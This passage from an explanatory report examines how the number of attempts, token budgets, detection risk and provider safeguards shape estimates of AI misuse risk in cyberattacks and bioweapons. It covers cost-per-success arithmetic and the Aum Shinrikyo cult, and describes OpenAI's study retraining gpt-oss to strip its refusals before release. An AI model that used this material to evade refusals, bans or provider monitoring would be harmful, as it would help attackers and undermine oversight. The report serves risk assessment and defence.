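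A language model can in principle do the same if its instructions include its earlier failures. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They used two openly downloadable models, the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In one experiment, each model had up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems, either starting afresh every time or seeing its recent failed proofs and their error messages.

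The models did better when they started afresh than when they saw their earlier failures. Qwen succeeded 62.8% of the time with fresh attempts and 44.5% when it saw its failures, though with so few problems this difference could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover the figures were 75.3% and 24.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Seeing failures also gave no advantage when both methods had the same number of tokens.

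Copying seems to be part of the reason. In a larger experiment, DeepSeek-Prover was shown one of its own failed proofs for each problem and reproduced that proof in 60.8% of its new attempts. When Li and Li instead showed it a failed proof of a different theorem, it reproduced its own earlier failure only 1.6% of the time and solved 33 problems rather than 14. When Qwen was shown a failed proof, the error messages improved its performance, but only to about the level it reached without seeing one.

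These are small models with no chance to experiment between attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, tested much stronger ones. It covers 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven tests, though not every model took every test. In the main experiment, six models took five tests:

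- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which the study used 12
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, which a language model scores against criteria written by doctors

The two remaining tests were AISI's own cyber tests, which earlier work had already run in a similar way.

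Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In both, it could submit an answer, keep working and resubmit, up to 999 times. With feedback, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, it showed a score) and stopped the run at the first fully correct one. Without feedback, the software only confirmed that the answer was saved. Runs could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test, and the software summarised earlier work when it became too long for the model to read at once. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

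Success rates rose between the first and last submissions on all five tests. Averaged over the two conditions, the rise was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 percentage points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained about 14 points, and TerminalBench about 10. Part of this gain comes from having another try rather than from learning.

Comparing the two conditions isolates what the model gains from knowing that it failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Where feedback helped, it seems to have kept the model searching. On every test except TerminalBench, over 90% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting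 the same answer.

The no-feedback figures are also based on lenient scoring, since a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model could not tell which. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

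An attacker breaking into a computer gets this kind of feedback automatically because the target responds, but someone asking for expert advice does not. The large gain from feedback on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could get from a model by asking repeatedly. The smaller gain on SWE-Bench Pro is closer to what a user with working software checks could expect.

### Many short attempts or one long one

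Learning within a run takes tokens, so an attacker with a fixed budget has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of runs from their length with a measure called pass@(k,T). It is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of interaction, such as searches or commands. Testers make a number of runs with the limit set at T, apply the usual pass@k estimator, and repeat this for other values of T.

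Some tasks need a minimum number of rounds, whatever the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that does not already know the answer must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. With T = 1, it cannot make the second search in any attempt. A network intrusion has the same structure when the password for one machine is stored on another.

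Zhai and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 questions of this two-step kind, with 64 runs per question at each limit. Gains from extra rounds levelled off at two searches, and beyond about eight attempts, adding attempts helped more than adding rounds. They also trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The trained version did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but it solved more of the 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts (81 against 77). The differences are small, but the original ranks higher by average success rate and the trained version ranks higher by pass@64.

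McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with stronger models, dividing a fixed number of tokens between one, two, five or ten runs. Their command-line, software and FrontierMath tasks are "stateful", meaning the model works in an environment that keeps its files and other changes, so starting a new run loses that progress. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are "stateless" because the model only has to produce an answer.

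| Test | Type | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Stateless | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stateless | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | Stateful | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | Stateful | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Stateful | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

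*Chance of at least one success with the same total number of tokens, averaged over six models. On HealthBench, success means a score above 0.38, the median.*

At the largest budget, ten short runs beat one long run on every test, but by only 3 to 6 points on the stateful tests. On those tests, one long run did better when the budget was below several million tokens. Splitting the budget also tended to help less with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one. The large gains on the stateless tests count only the best of ten answers, so they assume that someone can identify it.

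A real intruder may not face quite this choice. Each run in the experiment starts from nothing, but an intruder who obtains a password in one run can give it to the model at the start of the next. Tests that start each run from scratch may therefore understate what a series of attempts could achieve.

In cyber tests, long runs solve tasks that shorter ones miss. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports runs of up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI found a similar pattern on whole simulated networks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI cautions in the March report that its samples are too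 small for precise success rates, so a few of the tasks solved late might sometimes be solved with fewer tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 attempts at the smaller one. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, those 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, far more than the single long run. If it could only ever solve the same 5% of tasks, and always did, they would solve 5%. Choosing the better strategy therefore requires the results for each task, not just the average scores at the two budgets. To choose the length of a run, AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget with the lowest expected cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes.

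The budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can complete at a given success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that the 80% time horizon of the strongest models on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing at a fixed small budget can understate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

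AISI attributes this to the number of tokens long tasks need. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A low token limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, so those tasks look impossible however many short attempts the testers make.

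More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within about 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. AISI thinks this is because extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Advice on a biological weapon would also lack feedback until someone tested it in a laboratory, though HealthBench does not test dangerous biology. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different software around the model, or a less limited scoring method, might still reveal gains.

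The pattern also differs within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate records of an attack as a defender would. Success on Cybench rose with spending, though more for some models than others. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and models that cost more to run did not necessarily do better. Two tests are too few to conclude that extra spending generally helps attackers more than defenders.

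Published scores often come without the details needed for these comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the five tests in their main experiment. They could not find the token limit in 69% of them, the number of runs per task in 56%, or the number of answers a model could submit per run in 46%.

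## How many attempts could an actor plausibly make?

An actor's budget is one limit on k, the number of attempts. An actor with budget B who pays c per attempt can make B/c attempts. For example, at $10 per attempt, $1,000 pays for 100.

### What a success costs

Irregular published the expected cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) for two of its own cyber challenges. One involves a cryptographic scheme that its developers used incorrectly. The other requires moving laterally between machines and exploiting a "1-day", a software flaw that is public but still present on some systems.

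| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost of a run | Mean cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Lateral movement and 1-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue to the limit (100 steps in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second). But an attacker can't tell in advance which run will succeed, so has to pay for the failures too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the whole search, which also produced several dozen other findings, cost just under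 $20,000.

The expected cost per success is c/p, where c is the cost per attempt and p is the success probability. To see why, let N be the average number of attempts needed for a success. The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start over. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. At a success probability of 1.7%, that is about 59 attempts, which cost about $224 at $3.81 each.

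Actual spending can differ a lot from this average. On the first challenge, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 41 runs, which cost $156, but needs about 175 runs, which cost $667, for a 95% chance. On the second challenge, a 95% chance takes 71 runs and about $2,850.

The estimate can also be very uncertain. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind these figures, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that is the source, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. If no run succeeds, the expected cost can't be calculated. Irregular therefore wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since failing to solve a task after spending $10,000 is very different from giving up after $2.

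An attacker's cost per attempt may also differ from the testers' cost. A skilled group with its own tools might pay less, and a beginner who can't reproduce the testers' software might pay more. Prices also change over time. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 today and $50 a year later, and suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs.

Most tests also leave out some of an attacker's costs. *Beyond Success Rate* counts the cost of running the model and of paid look-ups, such as $1.29 for a domain name's ownership history, but not of servers, storage or people's time. Active defences on a real system would add more. For a cheap run, these extra costs could easily exceed the price of the tokens.

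### How much to spend on each run

An attacker can change the cost of an attempt by deciding when to abandon it. Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of runs that stop at $1, 4% of runs that stop at $5 and 8% of runs that stop at $20. Ignoring the small savings from runs that finish early, the average cost per success is about $1,000 with the $1 limit, $125 with the $5 limit and $250 with the $20 limit. The $20 limit gives the highest success rate, but an attacker who can retry as often as needed would choose the $5 limit.

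Cost per success is high when the limit on each run is very low, because almost no run has time to succeed. It falls as the limit rises and more runs reach the goal, then eventually rises again because most of the extra money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on some of their difficult cyber tasks. Testers who set the limit far from the point where cost per success is lowest will overstate what a success would cost an attacker.

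Even long runs can be cheap. AISI's runs, which were limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

### What different actors can afford

Analysts often sort attackers into the five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research institute RAND on protecting AI models from theft. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists. An OC3 operation has roughly ten people and $1 million. An OC5 operation is a top priority for one of the world's most capable cyber institutions and has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion over several years. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same tiers to set out how well developers would need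 to protect their research ideas.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an individual attempting misuse is a novice with less than $30,000. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.

| Actor | Budget | Attempts at $10 each | Success probability needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
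| Lone novice | $30,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| OC3 group | $1 million | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| OC5 operation | $1 billion | 100 million | 0.000003% |

*What each budget would buy if the actor spent all of it on independent runs at one task.*

No group would spend its whole budget this way, but the table shows that the price of running a model only weakly limits all three. The number of real attacks they can make depends more on people's time and the risk of being caught.

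*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates the number of attacks by an OC3 ransomware group, which locks a company's files, steals copies and demands payment. In its example, the group targets companies with 75 to 250 employees by exploiting known flaws in internet-facing systems. An attempt begins when the group first tries to exploit a flaw at a particular company, so one attempt is a whole attack and could include many runs of a model.

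Murray and colleagues first worked out how many attacks the group would have time for without useful help from AI. They assumed that half of the attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 person-days, which they rounded up to five. Six people working full time could then make six attacks a week. The researchers halved this to allow for time lost to coordination, which gives about 150 a year.

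Two other methods gave higher estimates. Court cases and records of ransomware groups suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. If 10% of attacks succeed, that implies about 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. The third estimate, 400, comes from assuming that the group needs about one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated, and that 30% of victims pay. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They found that software and equipment were too cheap to limit the number of attempts.

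With 200 attempts and a 10% success rate, the group can expect about 20 successful break-ins a year. Its chance of at least one is practically 100%, so pass@200 is almost useless for assessing this group. A better measure of the harm is the expected number of successes, which is the average success rate multiplied by the number of attempts.

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change nine kinds of attack. The number of attempts per actor was never the factor that changed most. The reasons included a greater risk of detection and a lack of the infrastructure for more attacks. However, most of these estimates came from a language model simulating various security experts. Nine human experts estimated the effects for the ransomware case only, and their estimated increases in risk were much larger than the model's.

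The estimates also date from 2025. Much of the 4.25 days is hands-on work inside the victim's network, and newer models have taken over whole simulated networks unaided. If AI cut the work per attack to a tenth, the same six people would have time for about 1,500 attacks a year. Whether they could make that many would depend on how often defenders or police caught them.

### When one failure can end the campaign

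Suppose an attacker with unlimited money and time succeeds on each attempt with probability p. After each failed attempt, defenders catch the attacker with probability d, which ends the campaign. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. Let S be the probability that the attacker ever succeeds.

The attacker can succeed on the first attempt, with probability p. The only other way is to fail without being caught, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and then succeed later. After an undetected failure, the attacker is in the same position as at the start, so the chance of eventual success is S again. Therefore:

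S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Moving the terms with S to one side gives S × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = p. The expression in square brackets multiplies out to p + d − pd, so:

S = p/(p + d − pd)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, S is 0.01/0.0595, so the attacker's chance of success can't exceed about 17%, however large the budget. Without detection, it would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew. The average campaign lasts 1/0.0595, or about 17 attempts, so the chance of success nears its limit quickly, reaching 8% within ten attempts and 16% within 50.

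| Chance of being caught after a failure | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 36% |

*Chance of ever succeeding, with an unlimited budget.*

Detection makes the success probability of a single attempt, p, matter much more. Without detection, an attacker can make up for a tenfold fall in p by trying ten times as often. If d is 5%, a fall in p from 1% to 0.1% cuts the chance of ever succeeding, S, from 17% to 2%, and the attacker can't make up the difference by paying for more attempts. When p is much smaller than d, S is close to p/d and so roughly proportional to p.

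The formula treats p and d as constant. In practice, a failed attempt may make defenders more alert, which raises d and lowers p, while an attacker who learns from failures may raise p.

The number of attempts an actor can make depends heavily on whether detection ends the campaign or only blocks one attack. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models the second case. An attack costs c and brings a benefit b unless it is blocked. The attacker's average profit per attack is b × (1 − blocking probability) − c, so attacking becomes unprofitable only when the blocking probability exceeds 1 − c/b.

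That model assumes every unblocked attack succeeds. If an unblocked attack succeeds only with probability p, c becomes c/p, the expected cost per success. Defenders would have to block more than 99% of attacks to make them unprofitable for an attacker who spends $965 per success and expects $100,000 from each. By contrast, if p were low, a 5% chance of being caught after each failure would end most campaigns early. Arresting attackers or permanently closing their route in can therefore reduce risk far more than blocking the same share of attacks one at a time.

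### Many ordinary targets or one guarded one

Indiscriminate cyberattacks have a low d. Irregular points out that the attackers are hard to identify, that public accusations may not bother some of them, and that defenders have to pick out real threats from many failed attacks and harmless traffic. Monitoring everything can cost defenders more than attacking costs the attackers.

Some of the work carries no risk of detection. OpenBSD's source code is public, so anyone can search it for flaws on their own computers, as Carlini and colleagues did, without others seeing the failed runs. An attacker risks detection only when they use a flaw against a real system. They could therefore realistically make a thousand attempts to find a flaw, even if they get only one or two chances to use it.

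In an attack on a single well-guarded system, by contrast, one failure may end the campaign. Irregular concludes that for such targets, a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more than cost. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of success per attempt and a 50% chance of being caught after each failure. The intruder's chance of ever succeeding is then 9.5%, less than twice the chance on the first attempt. For this threat model, the average success rate on the relevant task, or pass@k for a very small k, is a much better guide than pass@100.

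### Biological and chemical attempts

An attempt to make and use a biological weapon takes months of work, suitable materials and practical skill. The best-documented case of repeated attempts is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. According to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999), one leader put the cult's wealth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion.

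Aum first tried to release botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from vehicles in Tokyo in April 1990. It tried again in June 1993, around the wedding of Japan's crown prince, and later that month it tried to spread anthrax from one of its own buildings. None of these attempts is known to have injured anyone. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a review of an earlier attack by a different cult, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. That is about two a year over five years, compared with an estimated 200 a year for the ransomware group.

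These ten attempts were far from independent. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for the failures is that the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. If so, further attempts with the same material would have failed too. Aum also learned poorly from its failures. It released its supposed botulinum toxin even though tests on mice had shown no toxic effects.

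Bleek thinks the cult's methods of spreading the agents were too crude to cause many casualties, even with a dangerous strain. *Biosecurity Threat Posed by Botulinum Toxin* also attributes the failures with the toxin to mistakes in making or spreading it. The last attempt, in March 1995, may instead have failed because, according to Olson, a cult member chose not to put the toxin in the devices.

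The authorities did not notice the 1990 releases. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it resumed its biological work in 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell during the anthrax release. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So for years d was close to zero for failed biological attacks.

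Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 12 and injuring nearly 3,800. Richard Danzig, who led the study by Yuki and colleagues, explained why in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Someone with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, he said, but growing bacteria takes hands-on experience. Bleek reports that the cult also tried to assassinate people with several other chemical agents, without success.

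Police already had raids planned when the cult attacked the subway. They searched its sites across Japan within 48 hours and arrested more than 200 key members in the following days and weeks. A campaign can therefore continue through many failures and end soon after its first major success, too late to prevent the harm.

We can't tell from one unusual cult how many attempts other groups would make. Bleek attributes its failures to bungling as well as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a more competent group might do better. But the case suggests that a k of 100 or 1,000 is implausible for complete biological attacks, even for a group with a lot of money. Any help a model gave such a group would mainly make each attempt more likely to work. Larger values of k may still be realistic for the parts of the work that someone can do and check on a computer.

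### What AI providers can limit

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how often people use it for harm. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check requests and answers automatically, verify users' identities, cap usage, and suspend or report accounts. These measures can reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

A ban often costs an attacker time and money without ending the campaign. Let F be the cost of starting again after a ban, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to one. On average, (1 − p)/p failures come before each success, so the expected cost per success becomes:

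c/p + F × d × (1 − p)/p

Suppose 5% of failures on Irregular's first challenge led to a ban, and each ban cost $1,000. An attacker would average about three bans per success, raising the expected cost from $224 to about $3,100. If each ban also caused a week's delay, a success would take about three weeks longer on average.

Clymer and colleagues use time as the main cost. They define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks' work by a novice trying to cause large-scale harm, so one attempt can include hundreds of requests to a model. Their estimate of the yearly risk is:

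risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The integral is the novices' average chance of success.

Safeguards make the same progress take longer. Suppose a novice would make ten useful requests a day without safeguards, and so would need 20 days to make 200. If safeguards add 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

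To estimate the delay, the developer pays skilled testers to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many they obtain and how long it takes. Repeated bans would make this test slow and erratic, so the developer lets the testers continue but adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate group of testers estimates how long the penalty should be. The developer then plots requests answered against time spent, which is more useful for estimating k than a single refusal rate.

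Long attempts also give the developer time to respond. In an illustrative simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the chosen limit after all safeguards suddenly stopped working, because novices needed time to make progress. The researchers describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A cyberattack that an agent can finish in hours would be one such threat.

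A provider can also restrict who gets access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work, which cut k to zero for everyone else as long as the restriction held. But Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, as Willison noted on his blog.

These limits do not apply to models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, where the developer cannot monitor their requests or ban their account. The developer also cannot withdraw or correct copies already downloaded. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues therefore covers only models that people use through a provider.

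An actor who downloads a model's weights can run it as many times as their computing power and time allow. Attackers still have to avoid detection by their targets, and a biological attack still takes materials and laboratory skill. Downloadable weights therefore increase k most for work done entirely on the attacker's own computers, such as searching public code for flaws.

### Many actors with few attempts each

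The risk to society depends on the total number of attempts by all actors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method that Murray and colleagues use, multiplies the number of actors by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. In the ransomware example, ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would make 2,000 in total, and with a 10% success rate, about 200 would succeed.

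The number of actors may be harder to estimate than the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks, then estimated how many were the right size, chose similar victims and used the same methods. Their estimate was 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The top of this range is 40 times the bottom, compared with about seven times for attempts per group.

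If attempts are independent and nobody gets caught, the chance of at least one success is the same however the attempts are divided among actors. When each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, whether one person makes them all or 100 people make ten each. The division matters when attackers can be caught. If each failure carries a 5% chance of being caught, a person who plans 1,000 attempts has a 2% chance of ever succeeding. Among 100 people who each plan ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 55%, because catching one of them does not stop the others.

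Actors who use the same model may all fail for the same reason. If one finds a working method and shares it, the others may need only one attempt each.

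## When should the single worst result decide?

Suppose a model completes one of 100 dangerous tasks in 90% of attempts and never completes the other 99. Its average success rate is 0.9%. If the one task is taking over a power station's network, the power station is no safer because the model fails the other 99. Adding 100 more tasks that the model always fails would halve the average to 0.45% and leave the maximum, or worst case, at 90%, although the model would be as dangerous as before.

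An attacker needs only one route that works, so a test that averages over many routes can hide the one that matters. The maximum is also useful because "this system can take over a network" means that at least one way of doing it exists. A single success proves that, provided the marking was correct and the model did not, for example, find the answer online. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a success conclusively establishes the ability, but caution that it may not carry over to a different setting.

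Failing a dangerous task proves much less than succeeding at one. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, points out that it is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model could do it, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them. A person who can't do that may still be dangerous in other ways, and so may a model.

### Minimax and worst-group accuracy

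Wald (1945) studied a rule for deciding by the worst case, now known as minimax, in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Wald extended the theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949).

Suppose a developer must either publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers, and does not know whether attackers could get a dangerous ability out of it. If they can't, publishing causes no loss, while keeping the model on the servers loses 5 units of benefits. If they can, publishing causes 100 units of harm, while keeping the model on the servers causes a total loss of 20 units. A developer using minimax, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, would keep the model on its servers. A developer who minimises the average loss would do so only if the chance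 that attackers could get the dangerous ability were above about 6%. Minimax ignores that chance, so it is useful when nobody can estimate the chance, but it can sacrifice benefits to avoid a harm known to be very unlikely.

Wald calculates "risk" as an average over chance for each possible state of the world, then takes the maximum of those averages. The equivalent for a dangerous-capability test is the highest success probability of any task, not the luckiest result testers happened to see.

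Machine learning has a similar measure called worst-group accuracy. Here a high score is good, so the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. One example in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) grouped people by race and income. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 55% but only 8% for the worst group. Training to reduce the worst group's loss instead raised these figures to 70% and 56%.

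*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that large networks trained this way could fit every group's training examples perfectly and still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stronger limits on how closely the networks fitted their training data improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. So even if a model's worst result on the tested examples is good, it may still do badly on others.

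The choice of groups also matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that methods become too pessimistic when they guard against implausible worst cases. Testers of dangerous capabilities face the same problem when they decide which tasks and set-ups the maximum should cover.

### What does the maximum cover?

A success probability depends on the task, the prompt, the tools and any further training of the model. Writing p(t, q, s, w) for the success probability with task t, prompt q, tools s and trained weights w, the maximum is:

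M = max p(t, q, s, w), over every combination that the testers allow

Adding options to any of the four can raise M but never lower it. A result such as "the worst case was 20%" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the testers tried. A maximum taken only over tasks, with the released model and a standard prompt, could be far lower than one that also covers better tools.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much tools can matter. GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a cyber test. With different software from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, concludes that if a claim about a model's abilities omits the prompts, tools and other methods used, it is a claim about only one test configuration.

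Further training is the hardest option to limit. Without a limit, M would eventually include rebuilding the model from scratch, and every model would count as dangerous. Testers therefore need a threat model that specifies which changes an attacker could make. Someone using a model through a provider may be able to change only the prompt and the tools, while someone with the weights can retrain it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone who retrains an open model for harm can pass the new version on to others. One skilled group is therefore enough, and what the most capable attacker would be willing to share matters more than what the typical attacker could do with the weights.

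According to a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested versions of their models without the usual safeguards and reported results over several attempts. Neither had reported training a model specifically on the dangerous tasks.

### OpenAI's test of further training

OpenAI did this the following month, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model extensively but not build an equally good one from scratch.

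The researchers used one round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They blocked websites with published solutions so that a success would be evidence of skill.

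The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A retrained gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore probably be below that level too.

Further training made a large difference on some biology tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model already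 scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The retrained model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

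Wallace and colleagues also considered the maximum over repeated attempts. A curve fitted to their results suggested that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for searching public code but would probably deter attacks on live systems.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

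Wallace and colleagues may not have reached the true maximum, and they list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small, their software was simple, and they did not put back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the other open models, so they underestimated those models' worst cases and overstated how far gpt-oss advanced beyond them. Correcting this would strengthen their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But they also warn that a series of releases, each adding little risk, can still add up to a dangerous total.

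METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for reaching the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders could not check how close the worst result came to those thresholds.

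The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few developers seem to have followed the method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only leading open model known to have had published results from this kind of test before release.

### How luck raises the maximum

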